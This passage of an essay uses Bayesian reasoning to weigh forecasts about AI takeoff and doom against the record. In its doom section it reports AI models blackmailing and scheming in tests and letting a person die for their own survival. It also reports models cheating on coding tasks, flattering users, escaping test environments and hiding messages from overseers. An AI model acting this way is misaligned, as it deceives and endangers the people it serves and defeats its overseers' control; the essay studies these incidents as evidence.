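Each row's posterior is its product divided by 0.0082, the sum of the products. The probability of Prout's hypothesis falls only from 90 to 87.8 percent, while the probability that the measurement is accurate falls from 60 to 7.3 percent. Howson and Urbach concluded that Prout's followers were rational to keep the hypothesis and distrust the measurement. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a chapter of a philosophy thesis, reports that the conclusion still holds if the hypothesis starts at 70 percent. Its probability then falls to 65 percent, and the probability that the measurement is accurate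 falls to 21 percent.

With these likelihoods, the effect on the hypothesis has a simple form:

odds after = odds before × 2 × P(measurement is bad)

The first measurement of chlorine has a 40 percent chance of being bad, so it lowers the odds on Prout's hypothesis by a fifth, from 9 to 7.2. Suppose a much better chemist measures chlorine again, with only a 5 percent chance of error, and still gets a weight far from any whole number. The odds fall to 0.72, a probability of 42 percent. An equally good measurement of another element with a fractional weight would lower the probability to 7 percent. So it can be rational both to keep the hypothesis in 1815 and to give it up in 1860.

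Chalmers objects that Prout's followers derived the hypothesis from near-whole weights that chemists had measured with the same techniques. Anyone who decides those techniques are almost certainly unreliable loses much of the reason for starting at 90 percent, and treating the two probabilities as independent hides this. Chalmers also complains that someone dogmatic enough could offset any contrary evidence. That is true of someone who also distrusts each new measurement, but someone who trusts good measurements would have had to change their mind by 1860.

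*The Duhem Problem* adds that chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical of Prout's hypothesis. Suppose one of them gave it a probability of 20 percent and agreed with Howson and Urbach on everything else. The reading of 35.83 would lower that probability to 17 percent, and the sceptic's confidence in the measurement only from 60 to 50 percent. So a believer and a sceptic could both reason correctly from the same result, hardly change their minds about the hypothesis, and end up disagreeing sharply about the measurement.

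### Why rival theories matter

Dorling's own example was the moon, which astronomers had found to be speeding up slightly. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the observed amount, and astronomers celebrated. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the prediction. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter.

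Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 90 percent and the auxiliary assumption 60 percent. The failed prediction lowered the theory only to 89.7 percent but reduced the auxiliary assumption to 0.3 percent. Laplace's apparent success would have raised the theory to 99.6 percent. By these figures, one success offsets more than a hundred such failures, provided each failure concerns a different phenomenon and a new auxiliary assumption. This supports Lakatos's view that a programme's successes matter much more than its failures.

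Newton's theory escaped blame mainly because almost none of its serious rivals predicted the speeding-up either, not because astronomers were so sure of it. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, swapped the starting probabilities, giving the theory 60 percent and the auxiliary assumption 90. The theory still fell only to 56 percent, while the auxiliary assumption fell to 7. Dorling thought that at most about 2 percent of the probability astronomers gave to rival theories belonged to ones that could produce an effect of about the right size.

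Prout's hypothesis had the same protection, because the alternative was that atomic weights followed no pattern. If the only alternative had been a theory that predicted exactly 35.83, the likelihood in the third row of the table would be 1 instead of 0.01. The probability of Prout's hypothesis would then fall from 90 to 11 percent, and the probability that the measurement was accurate would rise to 89 percent.

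Dorling thinks theories about society rarely have this protection, because someone can usually find a plausible rival that predicted the awkward result. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, while nearly every rival theory predicted that they would rise. They rose, which badly damaged his theory. Worldviews about AI are more like Marx's theory than Newton's. If AI's economic effects arrive much more slowly than one worldview predicted, another will have predicted the slower pace.

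Dorling meant his work as an attack on Lakatos and Feyerabend's relaxed attitude to refutation. According to *The Duhem Problem*, he thought people could dismiss a failed prediction only if their theory was substantially more likely than not to begin with and no plausible rival readily explained the result. The thesis objects that this makes his method least helpful when two major theories compete. The calculation still works with a strong rival, as the example of 35.83 shows, but it needs a probability for the result under each theory, and in a real contest the two sides may disagree about those probabilities.

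### Can a formula divide the blame?

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a more general answer in 2001. He separated the effect that a result has on a theory by refuting the theory and auxiliary assumption *together* from any other effect it has. If the two are independent, the first part depends only on their starting probabilities:

P(theory) after = P(theory) × (1 − P(auxiliary)) / (1 − P(theory) × P(auxiliary))

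The formula agrees with common sense in some ways. A theory loses more probability when the auxiliary assumption was more probable, and a well-supported theory loses less than a doubtful one. The table compares the formula with the full calculations, all starting from 90 percent for the theory and 60 percent for the auxiliary assumption.

| Calculation | Theory afterwards | Auxiliary assumption afterwards |
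|---|---|---|
| Strevens's formula | 78% | 13% |
| Prout, with Howson and Urbach's likelihoods | 88% | 7% |
| The moon, with Dorling's likelihoods | 90% | 0.3% |
| Prout, with a rival that predicted 35.83 | 11% | 89% |

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's approach relies on a much stronger idealisation than it seems to. It gives the whole effect of the result on the theory only if the result bears on the theory solely by refuting the conjunction. The last row shows a case where this condition fails badly. It also fails when Dorling swaps the probabilities in his moon example. Strevens's formula would then cut the probability of Newton's theory from 60 to 13 percent, but Dorling's likelihoods leave it at 56 percent.

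Strevens replied that they had misunderstood his proposal, which was to isolate one part of the effect. That part is well defined, but deciding how much to believe a theory requires the whole effect, which no formula can calculate from the starting probabilities alone. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two approaches and also favors Dorling's.

Five years before Strevens's proposal, Mayo argued that calculations like Dorling's don't solve Duhem's problem. She calls Dorling's example a homework assignment, in which a philosopher looks for probabilities that give the answer scientists reached. Exchanging the theory and the auxiliary assumption throughout would give the opposite answer. Dorling's swap shows that this requires exchanging the likelihoods as well as the starting probabilities, and people can argue about the likelihoods by asking what the rival theories predict.

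Mayo is more persuasive about what scientists should do next. In her view, an anomaly counts against the main theory only if the auxiliary assumption has already passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. If it hasn't, the right conclusion may be that nobody yet knows what to blame. In 1815 nobody had tested the measurements of chlorine that severely. Stas's work over the following decades was that kind of test, and it showed that the measurements were not the problem.

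### The assumption missing from the list

The combination closest to the truth was that Prout's hypothesis is true and the measurement accurate, and Howson and Urbach's calculation gives it a probability of zero. It seemed impossible only because everyone in the example assumes that all chlorine atoms weigh the same. The chemist William Crookes suggested in 1886 that an element's atoms might differ in weight, but he couldn't test the idea.

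Leaving even a little room for such a mistake makes a difference. Suppose a follower of Prout starts at 90 percent and gives a 1 percent probability to some unknown false assumption that would let chlorine have any weight at all. Then suppose the measurements become so good that nobody can doubt them. Without that 1 percent, the probability of Prout's hypothesis would fall to zero. With it, the probability is

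(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08

At 8 percent, most chemists would have been right to work on something else, and a few would have been right to keep looking.

But the 1 percent is a guess about something nobody has thought of. Hartmann describes the same difficulty with new theories. A Bayesian can put them all in a "catch-all" hypothesis, but can't say what it predicts without knowing what is in it. Once physicists had found isotopes, chemists could calculate what isotopes implied about chlorine. Before then, the honest public score that Lakatos asked for would have included an unexplained pattern of near-whole numbers and an accurate measurement that didn't fit it.

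## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as a contest of research programmes

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog they then shared about how AI would come to surpass people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a 2011 rematch. The debate suits Lakatos's kind of appraisal because each man had a general theory, and people have been defending and revising both theories for 18 years. The debate is still going on, unlike the chemists' argument over Prout's hypothesis.

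### Two theories of how AI would grow

Yudkowsky expected a "foom", a fast and local jump in AI ability. In his scenario, a small team finds a few deep insights and builds an AI in a basement. The AI becomes good enough at AI research to redesign itself, and within weeks or even hours it is far ahead of everyone else. His main precedent was human intelligence. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar anatomy, yet humans took over the planet. He concluded that modest changes to a mind's design can bring enormous gains.

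Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the thinking, and that the world economy might then grow much faster. He doubted that one project could bring this about alone. His precedents were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each made growth much faster, but early adopters gained a smaller advantage each time because people had better ways to share innovations. He explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees by culture, since language let people accumulate know-how. He compared a mind to a city, which works well because of thousands of details that nobody could redesign all at once.

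Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools to help it build better tools, which seems like the kind of process that would lead to a foom. The tools were far ahead of their time, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Yudkowsky thought the loop had been too weak, because what the team produced did too little to increase its ability to produce more.

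Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to use only concepts, such as those from growth economics, that had already worked well on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to foresee it.

Neither man wrote down a hard core. A plausible one for Yudkowsky is that an AI able to do AI research will improve itself faster than the rest of the world can keep up. To get predictions about earlier systems, he added that perhaps ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, that ordinary hardware would be enough, and that AIs with different designs would struggle to use one another's knowledge. Hanson's hard core might be that broad ability comes from many small innovations, and that these spread.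 His auxiliary assumptions were that AI designs would converge on common standards, that an AI would need a huge store of knowledge, and that computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to come first than hand-written AI.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Unnecessary, since a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind | Progress comes mostly from cheaper hardware and more knowledge | Companies kept increasing the computing power they used |
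| General or specialised systems | One system that can learn many jobs | Many systems, each good in its own field | General models lead, even in competition mathematics |
| Leading developers | One small project pulls far ahead | Many firms that rely on one another | A few very large companies, months apart |
| Copying between firms | Hard, because designs differ | Easy once designs converge | Methods spread easily, but what a trained model has learned spreads less easily |
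| Speed | Weeks or hours | Fast growth shared by the whole economy | Rapid progress with no sudden jump |

Hanson's entry on specialised systems comes from Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's views, which Yudkowsky warned might be a caricature. Yudkowsky's entry on speed is less strict than it appears, because ten days after he defined "fast" as weeks or hours, he wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years.

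### How narrow is the keyhole?

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives his reason for expecting such speed. If better AI makes AI research faster, the process feeds on itself. He thought it should then either peter out or explode, because a gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A simple model shows how exact they would have to be. Let y stand for the AI's ability and suppose that

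dy/dt = m × y^p

The exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, ability becomes infinite after a finite time, so the model has to break down before then. When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. The table starts from a growth rate of 100 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| p | Ability after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
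|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 22,000 |
| 1.05 | 1 million |
| 1.1 | Infinite at exactly ten years |
| 2 | Infinite after one year |

A range of exponents on both sides of 1 therefore gives rapid growth over a decade without a sudden jump, so the keyhole is wider than Yudkowsky suggested. A higher starting growth rate shortens all these times in proportion, and he had reason to expect one, because computers run so much faster than neurons. He didn't think any mathematics could predict the path of a takeoff. One reader objected that he therefore couldn't rule out a takeoff lasting six months. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that someone can estimate how small a target is without predicting exactly where an asteroid will go, but his estimate of the target's size was also an intuition.

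### The 2023 retrospective

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn (2023) went through the 700-page collection and asked, for each issue, whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years. This amounts to an informal comparison of likelihoods.

Yudkowsky clearly won on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge, because its facts would lose their meaning if someone replaced the English words in them with random symbols. Hanson also expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened with language models. Yudkowsky earned less credit for expecting AI to arrive before copies of human brains, because both men were very unsure about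 dates.

1a3orn judged three other issues in Hanson's favour. AI designs converged, first on neural networks and then largely on one type, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers can now help with speech, images and text. Developers also reuse parts of trained networks in new systems, although Yudkowsky had expected two AIs' thoughts to be "effectively written in a different language". The computing power used in training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, which would have greatly surprised anyone who believed that a desktop computer was enough.

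It remained unclear how much AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated, and whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. On the first question, AlphaGo Zero favoured Yudkowsky, because in 2017 it learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. But language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which favoured Hanson. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but that other weightings could make the result a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

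Readers disputed even the verdicts that 1a3orn considered clear. Several would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing knowledge. Developers can merge two language models by averaging their internal numbers, but generally only if the models started from the same numbers and shared their early training. One reader doubted that anyone could easily combine the knowledge of two models that had each learned a fact the other hadn't. Hanson was right about sharing methods, and Yudkowsky was partly right about sharing what a particular trained system has learned.

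On computing power, one reader thought that sending modern chips back to 2008 would have sped up progress less than sending back the research papers that explain how to use them. Another noted that a good language model, once trained, can run on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that a fixed, subhuman model on a 2023 laptop hardly vindicates a claim about a learning, human-level mind on a 2008 computer.

A later reviewer compared all this to astrology, arguing that people should not still be disputing how a prediction turned out after its date has passed. Hanson had suggested the remedy during the debate, when Yudkowsky posted a list of failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hanson wrote that scoring forecasts requires a probability for each one and someone else's forecast of the same thing, but he and Yudkowsky supplied few of either.

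### What has changed since 2023

Some of the newer evidence favours Yudkowsky. One reply to 1a3orn agreed with Hanson about human knowledge because the leading systems mostly imitated experts and made few discoveries of their own. That was a fair description in 2023, but it doesn't fit the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. Hanson was right that the models need human writing, since they still start from it, but he was wrong if he meant that they could do little beyond it.

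Algorithms also matter more than they seemed to. At the growth rates from Alexander's review of Bio Anchors, 3.6-fold a year for physical compute and 10.7-fold for effective compute, hardware accounts for about 54 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale and better algorithms for 46 percent:

log(3.6) / log(10.7) ≈ 0.54

Yudkowsky expected algorithms to dominate, while Hanson gave new designs only a small share of the credit, so an even split fits neither view.

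The small project in a basement looks even less likely than it did in 2023. The leading developers are now very large companies, and their rivals are only months behind. Yudkowsky has said that AI depends on huge amounts of computing power because researchers haven't found the better methods that exist. That might be true, but it only explains the failed prediction after the fact. 1a3orn also pointed out that Yudkowsky now wants an international ban on very large clusters of chips, which would make less sense if clever algorithms on ordinary machines were the main danger.

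In December 2008, Yudkowsky considered a scenario that describes the years since 2012 well. In it, an AI performs many tasks well but can't redesign itself, runs on a huge amount of hardware, and improves fairly smoothly because its programmers keep pushing it along. He thought this less likely than an AI that improves itself, and said that if it happened, it would count as "a hit against me to some degree".

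Yudkowsky also predicted that if programmers push such an AI to the level of a very smart human and then somewhat beyond, progress should not simply stay smooth. This is the clearest test of his hard core in the debate. It also partly answers Feyerabend's complaint that Lakatos set no time limit, because it sets a limit based on ability instead of years.

But AI's abilities are too uneven for anyone to say exactly when it reaches that limit. In 2026 models were already better than people at many tasks, yet the *AI 2027* team didn't expect an AI that could replace a company's programmers until about 2028. A defender of Yudkowsky can reasonably say that the test hasn't started. That defence will fail if AI matches the best people at AI research and progress stays smooth for several more years.

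### The search for a bet

By 2021 Hanson's expectation that brain copies would come first had made his version of gradual progress look dated. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the main defender of a gradual takeoff became Paul Christiano, who had revived some of Hanson's arguments in 2018. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2021 and looked for events in the next few years that they could bet on.

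Yudkowsky and Christiano found very few near-term predictions on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky said they would both predict the near future by extending current trends for as long as those trends lasted. He named some events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect the high salaries either, and expected the $10 trillion only after people had faced the danger from AI.

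Christiano expected a period of very fast economic growth before the most dramatic changes, and Yudkowsky did not. But someone who bets against such growth can collect only when the end of the world is too close for the growth to happen first. Christiano also assumed that he gave a much higher probability than Yudkowsky to training runs costing $1 billion. Neither wrote down a number, so we can't measure how much credit Christiano deserves for his forecast, despite the enormous spending since then.

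Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one usable disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8 percent probability to an AI being good enough for a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem.

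In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, used no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also announced a gold within days, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

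Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in his favour:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

If this were the only evidence, and the two forecasts represented their authors' worldviews, someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now put about 67 percent on Yudkowsky being the better guide. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano worked out a similar case during the 2021 exchange, in which one side says 4 percent and the other 12. He would need to win eight such bets in a row to double the odds in his favour.

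Even a factor of two overstates how much evidence the medal gave about takeoff. Christiano had said beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether trends continue or on how companies invest before a takeoff, because few people had invested in automated proofs and there was hardly any trend to extend. Yudkowsky had spent even less time on his number. One reader who had posted 30 percent, without offering any theory of takeoff, did better than both. After the result, another reader admitted losing track of which models of AI progress had produced the disagreement.

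Christiano said that an early gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent. But the result supports parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's theories. Two companies reached the gold standard at almost the same time with somewhat different approaches, as Hanson's theory of shared progress would suggest. OpenAI's model was a general one, not built for the contest, which fits Yudkowsky's view that one system would learn many jobs.

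### Does the theory of doom test itself on present systems?

Yudkowsky's later work with Nate Soares puts more weight on what AIs want than on how they take off. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that today's training methods produce AIs whose preferences differ from anything their makers intended, much as evolution selected people for having children and they ended up liking ice cream. The book predicts that once such AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. It also argues that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, and that those ideas must then work the first time they are applied to a strong enough AI.

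In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called this closer to theology than science. They are the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The three ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence, not for evidence from a superintelligence, and say that a theory without such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable".

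The book's online appendix does offer evidence from existing systems. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed, and in a fictional scenario several models let a person die to ensure their own survival. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and chatbots drew some users into delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory that AIs have alien drives predicts behaviour like this, while the theory that AIs are easy to make nice does not.

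Barnett and colleagues answer that all these behaviours are rare, and that they fit human drives better than alien ones because people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing models and fixing what went wrong, and they count this as evidence for their own side.

Their best point concerns what Yudkowsky and Soares do with good behaviour. The book's defenders say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. That is reasonable, since an AI with almost any goals would pass such training. But bad behaviour can't support a theory unless its absence would have counted against it. Suppose the theory of alien drives gives a 90 percent probability to seeing incidents like these by 2025, and its rival gives 30 percent.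 Seeing them triples the odds in favour of alien drives. Not seeing them would have divided the odds by seven:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.3) = 1/7

Anyone who claims the first update has to accept that the second was possible. Yudkowsky and Soares published no such probabilities before the incidents.

Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. "Human drives" cover kindness as well as blackmail, so their theory could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. They also say the book's theory most naturally predicts that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone. But someone who believes the book would expect a weak AI to have little to gain from such a plot, so the absence of plots is little evidence for one view over the other.

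In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, defenders of the book objected to the demand for empirical evidence. They said that a sound argument about future systems doesn't become weaker because present systems can't yet show the problem, and that when researchers do demonstrate a problem in an experiment, critics call the experiment artificial. The first objection is right if the argument's premises are secure, but those premises are claims about what training does, and people can test them now.

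One such premise is the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues reject it because evolution can change only genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network and so gives developers much closer control. A forum reader replied that developers choose a fairly simple target and a rule for adjusting the network, which is roughly what genes do for a brain, and don't choose the connections themselves. Training could offer closer control in principle, but that doesn't show that developers have it.

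The forum also discussed whether Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting how AIs would misbehave. One participant thought not, because researchers already knew that AIs exploit flaws in the way people reward them. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding towards a goal, with no penalty for riding away, learned to ride in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track collected its rewards by driving back and forth along one straight section. Cheating by language models was therefore not a new kind of fact on Lakatos's original definition. Predicting how often highly capable models would cheat, or whether the cheating would persist as companies tried to train it away, would still have been new.

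The incidents of 2026, in which AIs broke out of test environments and hid messages from their overseers, came after the book and could have been a proper test, but neither side had said beforehand how many escapes it expected or how well companies would fix the problems. The book's supporters can say that developers have failed to instil the goals they wanted. But the book also divides AI into a weak stage, when it can't escape, and a later one, when it can kill everyone. Systems that sometimes escape but still can't defeat humanity fall between these stages, in the gradual range where Barnett and colleagues expect people to notice and correct problems.

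### Who writes down the hard core

Lakatos would judge each programme by whether its revisions predicted anything new. Hanson's best success was predicting, years before the transformer existed, that AI designs would converge. He derived this prediction from the history of other technologies, so it counts as novel under both of the definitions Lakatos used. His 2011 suggestion that Cyc might have too little knowledge, or the wrong kind, was a poorer revision because it explained the project's disappointing results without predicting anything else.

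Yudkowsky's most successful prediction was about the generality of modern AI. In 2008 he wrote that a system able to match people at biology research could also learn many other jobs. He has since claimed that he also predicted a simple design would generalise widely, but 1a3orn searched the debate and couldn't find a clear statement of this. His explanation for the importance of computing power has so far predicted nothing new. The Olympiad forecast did predict something new, but with a probability of only 16 percent.

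These verdicts depend on which claims belong to each theory's hard core and which are auxiliary assumptions, so stating the two theories differently can change the verdicts.

| Possible hard core | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a small team will build powerful AI on modest hardware | Looks wrong |
| Yudkowsky: one design can learn most human skills | Well supported |
| Yudkowsky: AI that can do AI research will leave the world behind | Not yet tested |
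| Hanson: people must build AI's knowledge into it piece by piece | Looks wrong |
| Hanson: ability comes from accumulated knowledge, hardware and shared improvements | Mostly supported |
| Hanson: no single project will overtake everyone else | True so far, but not yet tested |

Either man's programme can be called degenerating by a critic who chooses the first version or progressive by an admirer who chooses the second. The third version is closest to what they argued about, but there is the least evidence about it.

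The same problem came up in the forum discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One reader who was mostly convinced by the case for doom called the alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human motives would also be dangerous. Another answered that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would reject. Evidence that AIs have human-like drives would hardly affect the programme if the first reader is right, but would count against its central claim if the second is.

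After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's theory needed a new assumption, that the real world holds lessons which took people centuries to learn and which AIs can't absorb quickly. He proposed writing the assumption down and watching for evidence against it. Hanson replied that his theory hadn't changed, because it had always allowed narrow tools, such as a program that plays Go, to improve quickly without much human knowledge.

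## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology compared as Bayesian models

The verdicts on Hanson and Yudkowsky depended on how one stated each man's central claim. Bayesian model comparison needs only the probability that each worldview gave to what people later observed, so no one has to pick out a central claim. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* suit this method well, because they appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025 and most of the evidence has come in since.

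### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, illustrates this by comparing chess with driving. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to learn from driving on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess.

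"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in a real job, and that user counts overstate how much people rely on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduced their thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to shape the outcome. Many readers found this almost tautological. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the description and added that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, offered an explanation. If AI can do everything a person can do, but better, then obviously no jobs will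 be left, and if it can't, some obviously will. Each conclusion follows trivially from a premise that the other side rejects.

A real tautology is compatible with everything, so no evidence could count for or against it. The normal-technology view avoids this problem by giving a timescale of decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor resist saying much more. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. When the team pressed them about 2035 or 2045, they replied that this kind of scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. That is a fair reason not to write a story, but it doesn't justify avoiding forecasts, and they had already made one about 2027.

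### The joint statement

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

The two teams agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", by which they meant AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the present, with AIs still unable to discover new science independently.

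Strong AGI within a decade would count against the normal-technology view, but the statement contains no equally explicit test for *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI more likely than not within the decade, so its absence in 2035 would be weak evidence against their view. Suppose they give it a 60 percent chance and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 5 percent (neither side published a figure). Its arrival would then shift the odds towards *AI 2027* by a factor of 12, while its absence would shift them the other way by a factor of only about 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40).

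In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) added an exception, saying the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. The 2025 guide had argued that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI, though it conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. Once such an exception applies, the worldview itself makes no forecast that anyone can score. Narayanan did offer one forecast for that case, that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

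### Marginal likelihood and the price of vagueness

A worldview rarely gives a single probability for an observation. It allows for several possibilities, such as slower or faster progress, and each makes the observation more or less likely. The *marginal likelihood* is the average over those possibilities, weighted by how probable the worldview made each one beforehand:

P(data | worldview) = sum over settings of P(setting | worldview) × P(data | setting)

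The *Bayes factor* is one worldview's marginal likelihood divided by the other's. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds between the two worldviews by this factor gives the posterior odds.

One example is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Suppose someone had asked both camps for the chance of a score above 35 percent by November 2026. The numbers in the table and all the likelihoods below are invented, since neither camp has published any.

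| Pace of AI capabilities | Chance of a score above 35% | Weight under *AI 2027* | Weight under normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Steady | 0.1 | 25% | 50% |
| Rapid | 0.5 | 55% | 10% |
| **Marginal likelihood** | | **0.30** | **0.10** |

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. With these weights, the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of *AI 2027*. Comparing only the best-fitting setting of each worldview would give a tie, because both allow for rapid progress, and the probability of this result under rapid progress is 0.5 in both. The marginal likelihoods differ because they also depend on the prior probability each worldview assigns to rapid progress.

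It also penalises vagueness without anyone having to choose the size of the penalty. If the possible scores are divided into ten equal bands, a forecaster who has no idea gives each band a probability of 0.10. A bolder one gives 0.40 to each of two bands and 0.025 to each of the other eight. If the score lands in a favoured band, the bold forecaster will have given that result four times the probability the vague one did, and if it lands elsewhere, a quarter. Statisticians call this an Occam penalty, after the medieval philosopher's preference for simple explanations. It arises because probabilities have to add up to one, so a forecaster who covers more outcomes has less to put on each. Prout's followers incurred this penalty whenever they made their unit smaller, and the people who refitted World3 avoided it only because their measure of fit didn't include one.

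### Scoring one forecast at a time

The marginal likelihood of a long record sounds impossible to calculate, since nobody can say how probable a worldview made everything that happened between 2025 and 2026. The chain rule breaks it into manageable pieces:

P(x1, x2, x3) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2)

All of these probabilities are conditional on the worldview. Someone who holds it states a probability for the next observation, sees what happens, updates, and repeats. The product of the probabilities they gave to what happened is the marginal likelihood of the whole record. The statistician Philip Dawid based an approach to statistics on this fact in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential".

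Carlsmith used the same rule for his six premises, but he had to imagine having already learned that the earlier ones were true. People are bad at that, as Yudkowsky complained. A forecaster who works step by step already knows the earlier results and doesn't have to imagine them.

The one-step forecasts also reflect how the claims are linked, which a Brier score for forecasts made at the outset doesn't measure. If two people each give ten claims an 80 percent chance, their initial forecasts are identical. But someone who thinks a common cause makes the claims all come true or all fail will move to 100 percent for the rest once the first comes true, while someone who thinks they are independent will stay at 80.

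This comparison doesn't require grading the story of *AI 2027*. The stolen model weights and the whistleblower matter only if someone uses the worldview to forecast them. Padding a scenario with safe predictions no longer helps either, because a prediction that everyone makes with the same confidence leaves the odds unchanged.

### Four readings from 2026

The example's four readings include the Remote Labor Index result and revenue. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Revenue that high would have surprised most people, but presumably surprised believers in slow diffusion more.

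Measured uplift is evidence in the other direction. METR's newer range of 1.04 to 1.2 is low for anyone who expected an accelerating feedback loop.

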